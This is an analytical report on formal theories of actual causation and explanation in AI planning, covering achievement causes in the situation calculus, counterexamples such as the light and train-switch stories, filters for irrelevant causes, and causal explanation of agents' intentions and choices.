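### A proposition that the light contradicts

According to Khan and Soutchanski's proposition, the actions in a causal chain are enough to produce the effect, and no smaller selection of them is. The door that started open already called for an exception to the second half. The light gives a plain counterexample, which is not in their paper but follows from its definitions:

1. The second "on" is a direct contributor to the light's being on, because it was possible and turned that fact from false to true.
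2. An earlier contributor has to bring about the precondition and regressed effect of the later one. For the second "on", that condition is that the light is off. "Off" brought it about, and it lasted until the second "on".
3. The corresponding condition for "off" is that the light is on, which the first "on" brought about.
4. Nothing came before the first "on", so the chain cannot be extended. All three actions occurred, and the light stayed on to the end of the history. The three together are therefore an enduring producer, which is how Khan and Soutchanski define an actual achievement cause.

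By the proposition, no smaller selection of these actions should switch the light on from the start. But a single "on" does.

One detail of the printed definition could block this argument. The definition evaluates the later action's precondition in the fixed situation where that action occurred. Read literally, this makes the precondition always true, so no earlier action could have brought it about, and "off" would not count as a cause. But then the drive to the hacker's intersection would not count as a cause in Khan and Soutchanski's own car example either, and their causes would no longer match Batusov and Soutchanski's, even though one of their theorems requires the match. The push-button example avoids this problem because it has no preconditions. Its chain contains three presses on either reading, though one press is enough.

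The first half of the proposition still holds. When the search stops, the last condition left to explain must have been true from the start, because otherwise some action would have achieved it. That condition is exactly what the first action in the chain needs in order to occur and to set up the second, and so on to the outcome. The chain is therefore always sufficient, but it may be longer than necessary.

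The same reasoning gives a quick check for surplus actions. If the condition to explain in some round was already true at the start of the history, the actions found in earlier rounds would have been enough. In the light example, the condition to explain in round 2 was that the light was off. It was also off at the start, so the second "on" would have been enough.

### The train that arrives by either track

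Irrelevant causes can also depend on how an action theory divides up events. In Batusov and Soutchanski's version of the train story, the switch initially sends trains to the right. The engineer flips it, so the train passes the first junction onto the left-hand track, passes the second junction, where the tracks rejoin, and arrives. At the first junction, the train goes left if the switch is engaged and right if it is not. A single event, "pass the second junction", is possible from either track.

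Suppose we replace that event with two, "pass the second junction from the left" and "pass the second junction from the right", each possible only from the matching track. The switch and the first junction stay the same. The next table compares what remains to be explained after the procedure finds each action.

| Action found | Still to explain, with one event | Still to explain, with two events |
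|---|---|---|
| The train arrives | The train is past the second junction | The train is past the second junction |
| It passes the second junction | It is on the left or the right track | It is on the left track |
| It passes the first junction | It is approaching the first junction | It is approaching the first junction, and the switch is engaged or the train is already on the left track |
| The engineer flips the switch | Not found | It is approaching the first junction |

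With one event, the condition before the first junction includes "the switch is engaged or it is not", which is always true, so nothing needs to have made it true. With two events, only half of that condition remains. The flip made that half true, so the flip becomes an achievement cause of the arrival.

Batusov and Soutchanski describe their result as elaboration tolerant, meaning that it holds when detail is added, as long as the relation between the switch and the two tracks stays the same. The split keeps that relation and still reverses the result. *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality* (2023) argues more broadly that published solutions to this example, including Batusov and Soutchanski's, normally need a new model or give a completely different answer if one adds a neutral switch position or a third track that does not rejoin the others. The third track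 seems a less serious problem for the backward procedure. With a single event for the second junction, the condition before the first junction becomes "the switch does not point to the third track". The flip achieved that only if the switch pointed there before, in which case the flip should count as a cause.

Splitting the event is a plausible choice. A railway with a sensor on each track would log the two passages as different events, and a robot might likewise log "leave by the east corridor" and "leave by the west corridor" separately.

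The flip is also a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition in a model where each track has its own variable. Batusov and Soutchanski report that the definition does not count the flip as a cause in such a model, but this appears to be a mistake.

Batusov and Soutchanski also reply to critics who say the train story has the same structure as one in which an assassin poisons a victim's coffee and a backup would have done so otherwise. Most people think the poisoning caused the death but the flip did not cause the train's arrival, so a theory that treats the two stories alike must get one of them wrong. Batusov and Soutchanski answer that the assassin story has two competing actions, whereas the train story has an action and its absence. That is right for their action theory. But in the split version of the train story, getting onto the left track plays the same part as getting poison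 into the coffee, because each is the one thing the next event needs and each results from somebody's action.

According to *Enablers and Inhibitors in Causal Justifications of Logic Programs* (2016), in 2000 the philosopher Ned Hall counted flipping the switch as a cause of the train's arrival because it contributed to the train's taking its track, but in 2007 he sided with the common-sense view that it was not. The paper treats the switch position as an enabler of the route and leaves it out of the explanation of the arrival. It acknowledges that it is harder to make the switch a contributing cause of the route while keeping it irrelevant to the arrival.

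*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* proposes a principle that would rule out the flip as a cause in causal models. If a variable's value causes an outcome, then changing that value and letting everything else follow should not make the new value a cause of the same outcome. The switch violates this principle because the Halpern–Pearl test counts it as a cause whichever way it points. But the principle doesn't help with action histories. Leaving the switch alone is not an action, so it never appears in a causal chain and can't be compared with the flip.

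Ignoring which version of an event occurred would repair the procedure for the train but not for the parcel. The procedure would then look for what made any event with the same result possible, not just the event that occurred. For the train, that restores "on the left or the right track" and removes the flip. In the parcel history, the remote signal can also unlock the door and is always possible, so the same change removes the robot's key. Two ways past a junction seem like versions of one event, while a key and a remote signal seem like rivals, but the axioms don't distinguish the two cases.

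### Causes too obvious to mention

Every causal chain contains the action that completed the outcome. In the parcel history, that action is the delivery. In Batusov and Soutchanski's forest fire example, it is the outbreak of fire, which they call "obviously true, but not very useful" as a cause of the forest being on fire. They then look for earlier causes, but the outbreak stays in the chain.

Whether such a cause is useful depends on what the asker already knows. In the light example, the second "on" completed the outcome, and someone who last saw the light off would want to know about it. Someone who watched the robot put the parcel down learns nothing from hearing that the robot delivered it. They are probably asking how the robot got through a locked door. If so, it is better to run the procedure on the outcome "the door is unlocked", which returns the key and the unlocking.

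A blanket rule would be to report only deliberate actions. Munro and colleagues trace causes back to actions partly because the automatic events that directly produce a fact may not be relevant. For the forest fire, the rule leaves the match, which seems right. But in the split version of the train story, it removes the junctions and the arrival and leaves only the flip, which is the one event it should have removed.

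### In defence of the long chain

A defender of the procedure can reply that the chain is a correct record of how the outcome came about. On this occasion, the light is on because of the second press, and that press could not have happened if the light had been on already. If the engineer had left the switch alone, this particular passage from the left-hand track would not have occurred. Which parts of the chain are relevant depends on the question.

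This reply has some force. If the outcome is that the cooling system has failed twice, rather than that it is out of order, the repair becomes essential, because no smaller selection of the three events produces two failures. A plant manager who asks why the system failed again after a week of normal running may also suspect the repair. An accident investigator would be wrong to leave the repair out by default.

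But the reply doesn't fully justify the procedure. A person who asks why the light is on is asking about the state, and the procedure takes exactly that state as its outcome. It returns the same chain whether the person wants to know about the state or about the last press. Fitting the answer to the question therefore requires either a more careful statement of the outcome or a filter applied to the chain afterwards.

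### Deleting what cancels out

The most obvious filter removes groups of actions whose effects cancel. Planning researchers call the lowest-cost perfectly justified version of a plan a minimal reduction. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) describes an encoding by Salerno and colleagues for finding one, in which a planner goes through the original plan and either applies or skips each action.

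For the light, this filter leaves one press but does not determine which, because one can delete either "off" and the second "on" or the first "on" and "off". Only the second "on" explains why the light is on now, so the filter also needs a rule to keep the action that completed the outcome. With that rule, it gives the right result for both the light and the cooling system.

Minimal reduction goes wrong when the cancelled action was a threat. Suppose the door starts unlocked, a caretaker locks it, and the robot then takes the key, unlocks the door and delivers the parcel. The delivery alone would have been enough from the starting state, so a minimal reduction drops the locking, the key and the unlocking. But the unlocking is the natural thing to cite, for the same reason that the hiker's dodge explains the survival. The quick check based on the starting state fails in the same way.

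A less strict filter would delete only the events that changed nothing when they occurred, then apply the but-for test to each action in the chain, skipping any event that becomes impossible. The remote signal changed nothing, so the filter deletes it, and the test then keeps the key, the unlocking and the delivery. The caretaker's locking changed something, so it stays in the replay and the robot's unlocking still matters. For the light, only the second "on" passes the test. The filter is crude, because it would not delete a backup that also had a side effect, such as writing an entry in a log, and the unlocking would then fail the test again. It also keeps all three presses of the push-button.

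None of these deletions helps with the split train history. Without the flip, the train goes right, so the recorded passage from the left is impossible and the replay skips it. The arrival then becomes impossible too, which makes the flip appear necessary. This happens because the replay treats the train's movements as a fixed list. If we instead let natural events occur whenever their conditions hold, the train passes the second junction from the right and still arrives, so the flip fails the test. That is reasonable for trains, which follow the rails, but for a robot that chose the left corridor, we would need to know what it would have done if that corridor had been closed.

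Del Toro and colleagues study a different problem that suggests a further use. When the original plan exceeds a new budget, they look for the subsequence that achieves the most valuable goals within the limit. Their motivating cases include space missions, where operators may prefer skipping a task to uploading an unverified sequence of commands. An explanation program could set the cost of each event at 1, assign a value to each part of the outcome that the asker cares about, and limit the explanation to, say, four events.

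### Contrast with a stated alternative

A program can also take the person's question into account by asking for the foil, the alternative the person has in mind. If the foil is a history, the program can keep only the achievement causes missing from it.

Suppose a light was switched on, off, and on again. Someone who left the room after the "off" asks why the light is on rather than off. Their foil is "on, off", so the only missing cause is the second "on". Someone else, who left after the first "on", asks why anyone needed to switch the light on when it had been left on. Their foil is the first "on" alone, so the filter returns "off" and the second "on". The "off" is irrelevant to the first person's question but central to the second's, because it explains why the light had to be switched on again.

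The train example is similar. If the question is why the train arrived rather than breaking down before the first junction, the foil contains the flip, so the filter removes it. If the question is why the train came by the left track rather than the right, the foil has no flip, so the filter returns both the flip and the passage from the left. This is the only filter here that removes the flip when it is irrelevant and keeps it when it is relevant.

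The drawback is that the asker has to supply a suitable foil. If someone asks why the light is on rather than never having been touched, the foil is an empty history and the answer includes all three presses. A program could generate the foil, as the method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* does for plans, but a generated foil could contain its own cancelling pairs of actions.

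### Normality

Many questions have no foil, and people then seem to compare what happened with what normally happens. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) builds this comparison into the definition of a cause. In its example, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. The flowers would have lived with different weather or with watering, so counterfactuals alone don't distinguish the weather from the neglect. Some philosophers nevertheless call only the weather a cause, and others disagree.

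Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are. A cause is a better candidate if the world that reveals the outcome's dependence on it is more normal, and people call the best candidate "the" cause. Two people can agree about every counterfactual and still disagree about the cause because they rank worlds differently. Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave open which considerations should determine the ranking.

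This approach can distinguish the flip from the robot's unlocking. It starts from the 2005 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, which allows other variables to take values they never had. To show that the delivery depended on the robot's unlocking, we can consider an ordinary world where nobody sent the remote signal and the robot left the door locked. To show that the arrival depended on the flip, we have to consider a very strange world where the switch points right and the train is on neither track. Any sensible ranking of worlds by how strange they are therefore makes the flip a poor cause.

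Ranking events by how unusual they are helps less when a history includes undoing. In the cooling system's chain, failures are unusual and repairs after a failure are expected, so the ranking would exclude the repair but keep the first failure. For the light, all three presses are equally ordinary, so the ranking would not separate them. The method handles obvious causes better. It would be abnormal for a delivery robot not to deliver, which counts against citing the delivery. But fetching the key and unlocking the door are also routine, so the same reasoning counts against citing them. The method seems most useful when something out of the ordinary, such as a door wedged open, contributed to the outcome.

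### Degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a number that measures how much must change before the outcome depends on an event. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, give the form that suits the modified definition. If X = x is not part of any cause of φ, its degree of responsibility is 0. Otherwise it is

dr = 1/k, where k is the smallest possible value of |**X**| + |**W**|.

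Here **X** is a cause that includes X = x, **W** is the set of variables held at their actual values to show the dependence, and the bars denote the number of variables in a set. If a plan needs n tasks and nobody does any of them, the n omissions are jointly the cause of the failure and each has degree 1/n.

The table applies the formula to the earlier examples. For the parcel history, it uses the causal model that records which unlocking worked. The train model has a variable for each track, and the light model has a variable for each press and another for the light's state after that press.

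| Event | What shows the dependence | k | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "on" | Changing it alone | 1 | 1 |
| "Off", or the first "on" | Nothing; not part of a cause | – | 0 |
| Flipping the switch | Changing it while holding "went right" at 0 | 2 | 1/2 |
| The delivery attempt | Changing it alone | 1 | 1 |
| The robot's unlocking | Changing it while holding "the signal releases the lock" at 0 | 2 | 1/2 |
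| Taking the key | Changing it while holding "the signal releases the lock" at 0 | 2 | 1/2 |
| The remote signal | Nothing; not part of a cause | – | 0 |

In the light example, "off" correctly gets 0, whereas the backward procedure counts it as a full achievement cause. This doesn't contradict Batusov and Soutchanski's theorem, which concerns translated models where a variable never changes its value.

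The other results are less encouraging. The flip has the same degree as the robot's unlocking, so no threshold can remove one and keep the other. The delivery attempt, the most obvious cause in the parcel history, has the highest degree. The formula measures how easily the outcome could be made to depend on an event. It was meant for dividing responsibility, and an obvious cause can bear a lot of responsibility, so this is not really a fault in the formula.

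The degree of blame extends the formula to uncertainty about what happened. It is the average degree of responsibility across all the models and contexts one considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an investigator is 80% sure that the robot's key came first and thinks there is a 20% chance that the key and the signal released the lock together. In the second case, the two unlockings are jointly a cause and each has degree of responsibility 1/2. The signal's degree of blame is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1, and that of the robot's unlocking is 0.5.

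### Which causes people select

Experiments can test whether a filter matches people's causal judgements. Khan and Soutchanski cite work by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues, in which participants' judgements changed strongly when the researchers varied what would otherwise have happened but kept the actual events fixed. The judgements changed much less when the researchers varied how the outcome came about but kept the alternatives fixed. This suggests that people would reject both "off" and the flip, which affected only how the outcome came about.

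Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, studied selection directly, but they asked about beliefs rather than past actions. Forty-one participants in the United States watched animations of a player looking for keys hidden in boxes. The keys opened coloured doors on the way to a treasure chest. After each animation, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one as a description. The instructions did not mention explanation. The paper describes 18 scenarios on six maps, but also reports that each participant completed 21.

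The statements were all plausible, so participants could not choose between them by truth alone. For example, when the player walks to box 1, "the player thinks there is a blue key in box 1" seems a better description than "the player believes that box 2 is empty", even if the second is almost certainly true. The second statement is like an irrelevant achievement cause, but for beliefs.

Ying and colleagues compared the rankings with three measures. Accuracy was the probability that the statement was true, given what the player had done. Informativity was how much the statement would tell a listener who could see the scene but had not drawn conclusions from the player's actions. Causal relevance combined the probability that the player would have acted differently without the belief (necessity) with the probability that the player would have acted the same way with it (sufficiency). Ying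 and colleagues multiplied necessity by the belief's abnormality and sufficiency by its normality. Earlier studies had found that people prefer abnormal causes when several are necessary and normal ones when several are sufficient.

| Measure | Correlation with people's average rankings |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 |
| Informativity | 0.43 |
| Accuracy and informativity | 0.68 |
| Causal relevance | 0.81 |
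| All three | 0.82 |

Causal relevance alone did almost as well as all three measures together. The comparison probably favors causal relevance somewhat. Using only plausible statements left less for accuracy to explain, and Ying and colleagues fitted the weights to the same rankings they then used to score the model. The causal measure had two adjustable weights, while accuracy and informativity had one each. One of the causal weights also ended at the top of its permitted range, so the balance between necessity and sufficiency is uncertain. Still, the large gap between 0.81 and 0.43 is evidence that people leave out true statements that made no difference to what the agent did.

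If we use the same measure to filter past actions, a zero in either part makes the whole score zero, whatever the weights. "Off" scores zero because it wasn't necessary for the light to be on. A delivery that was certain to follow once the door was open is an obvious cause, and it also scores zero because it has no abnormality. But the robot's unlocking scores zero too, because the remote signal would have opened the door without it. A program therefore still has to deal with preemption before using such a measure.

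## Explaining the agent's choice by the causes of its knowledge and intentions

The causal chain for the parcel delivery contains the key, the unlocking and the delivery. None of these explains why the robot used the front door when it could have gone round to the back. That question is about a choice, and people usually explain choices by citing what the agent wanted and believed.

### Reasons and causes

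Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, distinguish a person's reasons from other causes of her action. Reasons are the beliefs, desires and valuings in light of which someone forms an intention. If Jessie punished her son because she thought he had broken the window, that belief was her reason. Someone might also explain the punishment by saying that Jessie is a tyrant, but she would hardly have reasoned that she should punish her son because she was a tyrant. Her character belongs to the causal history of her reason, and it may have led to the punishment without her being aware of it.

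Causal history can also lie outside the person. Someone explaining why she cleaned her desk might say that it would help her study, which is a reason. She might also say that she is compulsively neat, or that her parents always made her keep things organised. Both may be true and may have influenced her, but she had neither in mind when she decided to clean.

Malle also recognises a kind of explanation for intentional acts that cites enabling factors, which explain how the act succeeded rather than why the person chose it. Most of the causes that the backward search finds are enabling factors. The key enabled the unlocking, and the unlocking enabled the delivery. A burglar could take the key and unlock the door for quite different reasons, and the causal chain up to that point would be the same.

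In a user study, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) found that people also look for purposes in the behaviour of machines (*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*). An explanation that gives only enabling factors is therefore likely to disappoint someone who asks about a robot's choice.

### How knowledge enters a causal chain

Khan and Lespérance (2021), in *Knowing Why*, extend the definition of achievement causes to cover what agents know. At any moment, an agent considers one or more situations possible, and it knows a fact if the fact holds in all of them:

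Know(Φ, s) ≝ ∀s′. K(s′, s) ⊃ Φ[s′]

K(s′, s) means that in situation s the agent thinks it could be in s′. A sensing action, such as reading a display, rules out the situations that disagree with the result, and being told something rules out the situations where the message is false. Actions therefore change knowledge just as they change the state of a lock, so one can ask which action made "the agent knows Φ" true from then on.

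In one example, a thief steals a bank card and uses it to withdraw $500. Withdrawing money requires having the card and knowing its PIN.

| Time | What the thief does | Cause of knowing the PIN? | Cause of having $500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes to the bank | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Waits in the queue | No | No |
| 2 | Peeks at a customer's PIN | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Leaves the queue | No | No |
| 4 | Steals the card | No | Yes |
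| 5 | Drinks a coffee | No | No |
| 6 | Withdraws $500 | No | Yes |

Peeking changes only what the thief knows, but it is a cause of a physical outcome because the withdrawal has a knowledge precondition. It is still an enabling factor, so the causal chain explains how the thief was able to withdraw the money but not why the thief wanted it.

### Knowing some causes and not others

An agent may not know what caused an outcome, even if it saw every action. Khan and Lespérance describe a robot that is holding a block. It drops the block, quenches it (which makes it fragile), quenches a second block, then picks up the first block and drops it again. At the end the first block is broken. That block was sturdy at the start, so the first drop did no damage, but the robot does not know this.

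| Action | Cause if the block was sturdy? | Cause if it was already fragile? | What the robot knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the first block | Yes | Yes | It is a cause |
| Quenches the first block | Yes | No | Unsure |
| Quenches the second block | No | No | It is not a cause |
| Picks up the first block | Yes | No | Unsure |
| Drops it again | Yes | No | Unsure |

The robot can learn the causes by checking what the block is made of, provided it knows that only glass blocks were fragile at the start. The block is not glass, so it was sturdy, and the robot now knows the whole causal chain. Khan and Lespérance prove that a yes-or-no check reveals all the causes of an outcome if the outcome has the same causes in every situation consistent with the check's result as in the actual situation. The robot keeps this knowledge as long as it knows that the outcome still holds.

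However, it is doubtful whether the first drop, the only cause that the robot knew before the check, should count as a cause. If the block was sturdy, the first drop only let the robot pick up a block that it had already been holding. This is the same pattern as the light that someone switched on, off and on again. Without the first drop, the robot would have quenched the block in its hand and then dropped it, and the block would still have broken. If we exclude such irrelevant achievement causes, the robot knew none of the causes until it checked the material.

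### From an outcome to an intention

Khan points out that the 2021 account leaves out motivation. *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Rostamigiv and Khan, 2023) sketches a version that includes it. Each agent has a prioritized list of goals, which may conflict. Its intentions are the highest-priority goals that are consistent with each other and with what the agent knows. One agent can ask another to adopt a goal, and in this model the other always does. "The drone intends to visit B" is then a condition that actions can make true or false, so the backward search can look for its causes.

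An action *a* explains an outcome φ in a history if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. *a* is a cause of φ.
2. Some other action *a*′ explains φ, the agent that performed *a*′ did so with the intention ψ, and *a* caused that intention.

The second condition can apply repeatedly. If a request explains the outcome, one can look for the intention behind the request, and then for what caused that intention.

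The example has two rescue drones and a controller. A drone can fly from its base to its destination through location A or B. Drone 1's first priority is to reach the destination, and its second is to visit A on the way. The controller knows there is a thunderstorm at A, but drone 1 does not. A drone cannot fly to a place where it knows there is a storm.

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Drone 1 takes off |
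| 2 | The controller tells drone 1 about the storm at A |
| 3 | The controller asks drone 1 to visit B |
| 4 | The controller tells drone 2 about the storm |
| 5 | The controller sends a request to drone 2 |
| 6 | Drone 1 flies to B |
| 7 | Drone 1 flies to the destination |

The question is why drone 1 visited B instead of A, its usual destination. The first condition gives the flight at step 6 as a cause. By the definition of achievement causes, it should also give the take-off, since the drone must be airborne to fly there. A goal recogniser, a program that infers intentions from behaviour, then supplies the intention behind the flight, which is to visit B. According to Rostamigiv and Khan, the only cause of this intention was the request at step 3, so the request also explains the visit. The chain ends there because the controller starts with no goals and nothing in the history gives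 it any.

### The missing storm

In Rostamigiv and Khan's analysis, the storm warning is not part of the explanation of the detour, though most people would presumably mention the storm. Drone 1 obeys every request, so even in fine weather it would have adopted the goal of visiting B. The storm was presumably the controller's reason for making the request. But the controller knew about the storm from the start, and only actions in the history can be explanations.

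The request also may not have caused the intention. In models of this kind, an agent usually intends whatever happens in every future consistent with its chosen goals and its knowledge. After the warning, drone 1 could no longer fly to A, and the only other way to its destination was through B, so every future in which it achieved its first priority included a visit to B. On this reading, drone 1 intended to visit B before the controller asked, so the warning caused the intention and preempted the request, much as the robot's key preempted the remote signal.

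Rostamigiv and Khan's result seems to depend on a narrower notion of intention, in which an agent intends only the goals it has explicitly adopted. This would avoid treating every foreseeable side effect as an intention, but it would leave the storm out of the answer.

### What the account takes for granted

The definition relies on the recogniser being right. If it is wrong, the second condition finds the causes of an intention that the agent never had. A planner that explains its own plan can look up its goals, but an outside observer has to infer the agent's goals.

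Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a way to do this for self-driving cars. From records of real driving, a program builds a graph of states and estimates how often the car takes each action in each state and what follows. The car's intention to do something, such as let a pedestrian cross, is the probability that it will eventually do so from its current state. Each step along the way contributes

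P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

where the first factor reflects the car's choice of action *a* and the second reflects how the surroundings respond. As Montese points out, the result mixes how much the car favours an outcome with how easy the outcome is to reach. For example, a car stuck behind a bus will almost certainly stop, whether or not its program favours stopping. Montese therefore also calculates the highest value that the car could attain by choosing every action with that outcome in mind. If the actual value is well below this, the car was probably not pursuing the outcome wholeheartedly.

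Another difficulty is that existing recognition methods either assume that an agent has one goal or pick out the most probable ones. In Montese's main example, a car about to change lanes brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in. The car had been trying both to change lanes and to stay safe, and it gave up the lane change for safety. Rostamigiv and Khan's ranked goals could represent this, but only if the recogniser supplied both intentions.

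Assuming that agents always obey overstates the power of requests. If a drone can refuse, the request explains its flight only together with whatever made it comply, such as a standing goal of following the controller's instructions or the lack of a more urgent task. Rostamigiv and Khan acknowledge further limits: actions have fixed effects, every agent observes every action, the order of the actions is known, and the definition covers only achievement causes. Khan and Lespérance also assume that actions are observable. The other people in the bank therefore see the thief peeking, which a real thief would try to prevent, although they do not learn the PIN.

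A more basic problem is that both models deal only with knowledge, which is true by definition. Jessie punished her son because she thought he had broken the window, and that remains her reason even if he was innocent. A robot may fetch a key because it wrongly believes that a door is locked. Khan and Lespérance leave such beliefs to future work.

The treasure-hunt model by Ying and colleagues does allow false beliefs, and in many of their scenarios the player changes course after opening an empty box. Their measure of causal relevance tests whether a belief influenced a choice, whereas Khan and Lespérance's method identifies where the knowledge came from. An explanation of the robot's trip to fetch the key would ideally include both.

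The listener's beliefs matter too. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) defines explanation in terms of how agents revise their beliefs. As Rostamigiv and Khan summarise it, one statement explains another to someone if accepting the first leads that person to believe the second, without contradiction. The storm could then count as an explanation again, since hearing about it would help a listener see why the drone avoided A. But the condition does not by itself require the first statement to describe a cause of what the second describes.

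### A planner that picked the cheapest plan

Suppose a user asks the parcel robot for a delivery. Its planner finds a plan through the front door with a cost of 4 and a plan through the back door with a cost of 6, and it picks the one with the lower cost. The user then asks why the robot used the front door.

Rostamigiv and Khan's definition gives a true answer, but one that doesn't explain the choice of door. The unlocking helped to cause the delivery, the agent unlocked the door intending to deliver the parcel, and the user's request caused that intention. The same request would have explained a delivery through the back door equally well. The costs do not appear in the answer because they were in the planner's model from the start and comparing them is not an event in the history.

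For the comparison to be a cause of the choice, the modeller would have to add it to the history as a kind of sensing action, and also treat the choice of a plan as an action with the precondition that the planner knows of no lower-cost plan. The second change is needed because peeking at the PIN was a cause of the thief's having the money only because the withdrawal required knowing the PIN, whereas the robot can go through the front door without knowing the cost of the back route.

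In Knobe and Malle's terms, the lower cost is a reason, or at least the nearest thing a planner has to one, because the planner used it in deciding. The fact that the program minimises cost rather than, say, risk is more like a character trait, and belongs to the causal history of the reason, along with the developer's decision to write the program that way.

### Comparing the choice with the expected alternative

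The user who asks why the robot used the front door probably expected it to use the back. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents a method for answering questions of the form "why did you do X instead of F?". The method applies to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which choose among ready-made ways of achieving their goals based on current conditions. A tree represents these options, with goals at the branching points and actions at the ends.

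In the running example, an agent wants coffee. It can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen, for which it needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can get better free coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. Ann is out, the agent has money, and a colleague's card is available. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

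- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If a user asks why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, the method removes the parts of the explanation that apply equally to both. It finds the point in the tree where the two options separate and keeps what is relevant from there down. The remaining explanation is that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. If the user does not state an alternative, the method combines the answers for every alternative the agent could have started with at that point.

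How much shorter the contrastive answer is depends on where the options separate in the tree. If the question is why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop, the options separate at the top, and by Winikoff's definition all six parts of the answer remain. These include Ann being out, which has nothing to do with the choice between the kitchen and the shop. Across 1,000 randomly generated trees, though, the method shortened explanations considerably. Once the full answer had more than ten parts, the typical length of the contrastive answer stayed about the same however long the full answer was.

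The preferences are a weaker part of the method. In its basic form, the evidence that the agent preferred the kitchen to the shop is that it chose the kitchen when both were available. This makes the explanation "It chose the kitchen because it preferred the kitchen" nearly circular. Winikoff notes that information about what makes each option valuable, such as its price, can be added. A cost-minimising planner already has this information.

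Winikoff also tested the explanations on people, using descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. The analysis covered 104 participants, who saw contrastive explanations, full explanations or none. Those who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who saw full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But when participants compared the two directly, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six scenarios and the full one in two others. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, participants who saw full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who saw none.

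Preferences were probably mixed partly because the program sometimes chose the wrong alternative. In one scenario, the contrastive answer explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. It therefore left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which participants may have wanted to know. Winikoff recommends letting users state the alternative themselves. The study measured trust and self-assessed understanding, so it does not establish whether contrastive explanations help people predict what a system will do.

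Planners usually have no tree of ready-made options, so the program has to construct the alternative. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes how it can do this by making a new plan with the user's suggestion as a constraint. For the parcel robot, the program would answer that going through the back door raises the plan's cost from 4 to 6. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) proposes an algorithm that describes only the differences between two plans, which makes the explanation quicker to deliver.

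A general fact about plans is sometimes more useful than a single alternative plan. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes explanations in which one property of a plan entails another, meaning that every plan with the first property also has the second. For example, a user who suggests using the back door might learn that every plan that uses it misses the delivery deadline, so no variation on the suggestion would have worked.

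*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) relates questions about a robot's actions to Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. On the second rung, a robot can explain why it is going to do something by using its current plan and its knowledge of what actions do. The question "Why did you do this instead of that?" belongs on the third rung, because the robot has to go back over its plan and work out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

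However, comparing plans does not establish why the planner chose one of them. Two planners might both send the robot through the front door, one because it looks for the lowest-cost plan and the other because it stops at the first plan that works. In both cases the comparison shows that the back route costs 2 more, but only the first planner chose the front door for that reason. One could tell the planners apart by raising the cost of the front route above 6 and running both again. The first would switch to the back door, while the second might well stay with the front.

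This is a but-for test applied to a reason, and like other but-for tests, it can miss a reason when another would have led to the same choice. Suppose the back route would also have missed the deadline. The first planner would then keep to the front door even at the higher cost, which makes the cost seem irrelevant. But it may have rejected the back route on cost before checking the deadline. Only a record of the planner's search could show which reason it used.

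## Uncertain outcomes, continuous change and the cost of computing causes

So far, this report has assumed that an action always has the same effect in the same state, and has it immediately. But keys jam, and rooms take time to warm up. Dropping these assumptions changes which actions count as causes and can make the causes much harder to compute.

### Actions that can turn out in several ways

*Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) uses a version of the situation calculus that splits each action into the agent's choice, such as a robot's move to another location, and the environment's subsequent reaction, such as whether the move leaves the robot vulnerable to attack. The environment cannot block an action whose preconditions hold, but the agent does not control the reaction and may never learn what it was.

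If the log records the reactions, the ordinary backward search still works. If it records only what the agent did, the same list of actions fits several possible executions, and these may have different causes. Khan and colleagues therefore use two notions, which they first proposed with a fourth co-author in 2024:

- An action **possibly causes** an outcome if it is a cause in at least one execution that ends with the outcome.
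- An action **certainly causes** an outcome if it is a cause in every execution that ends with the outcome.

Executions that end without the outcome don't count, because somebody has already observed the outcome.

In their example, a robot sends a message from location 0 and then moves to locations 1, 2 and 3 in turn. Locations 1 and 2 are risky, so moving to either may make the robot vulnerable, and it then stays vulnerable. The robot is vulnerable at the end, but the log does not show when it became vulnerable.

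| Reaction to the move to 1 | Reaction to the move to 2 | Vulnerable at the end? | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Yes | Move to 1 |
| Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Yes | Move to 1 |
| Not vulnerable | Vulnerable | Yes | Moves to 1 and 2 |
| Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable | No | Excluded |

The move to location 1 certainly causes the vulnerability, and the move to location 2 possibly causes it. The message and the last move are not possible causes. However, the certain cause plays different roles in different executions. In the first two rows, moving to location 1 exposed the robot. In the third, it only brought the robot to the place from which a later move exposed it.

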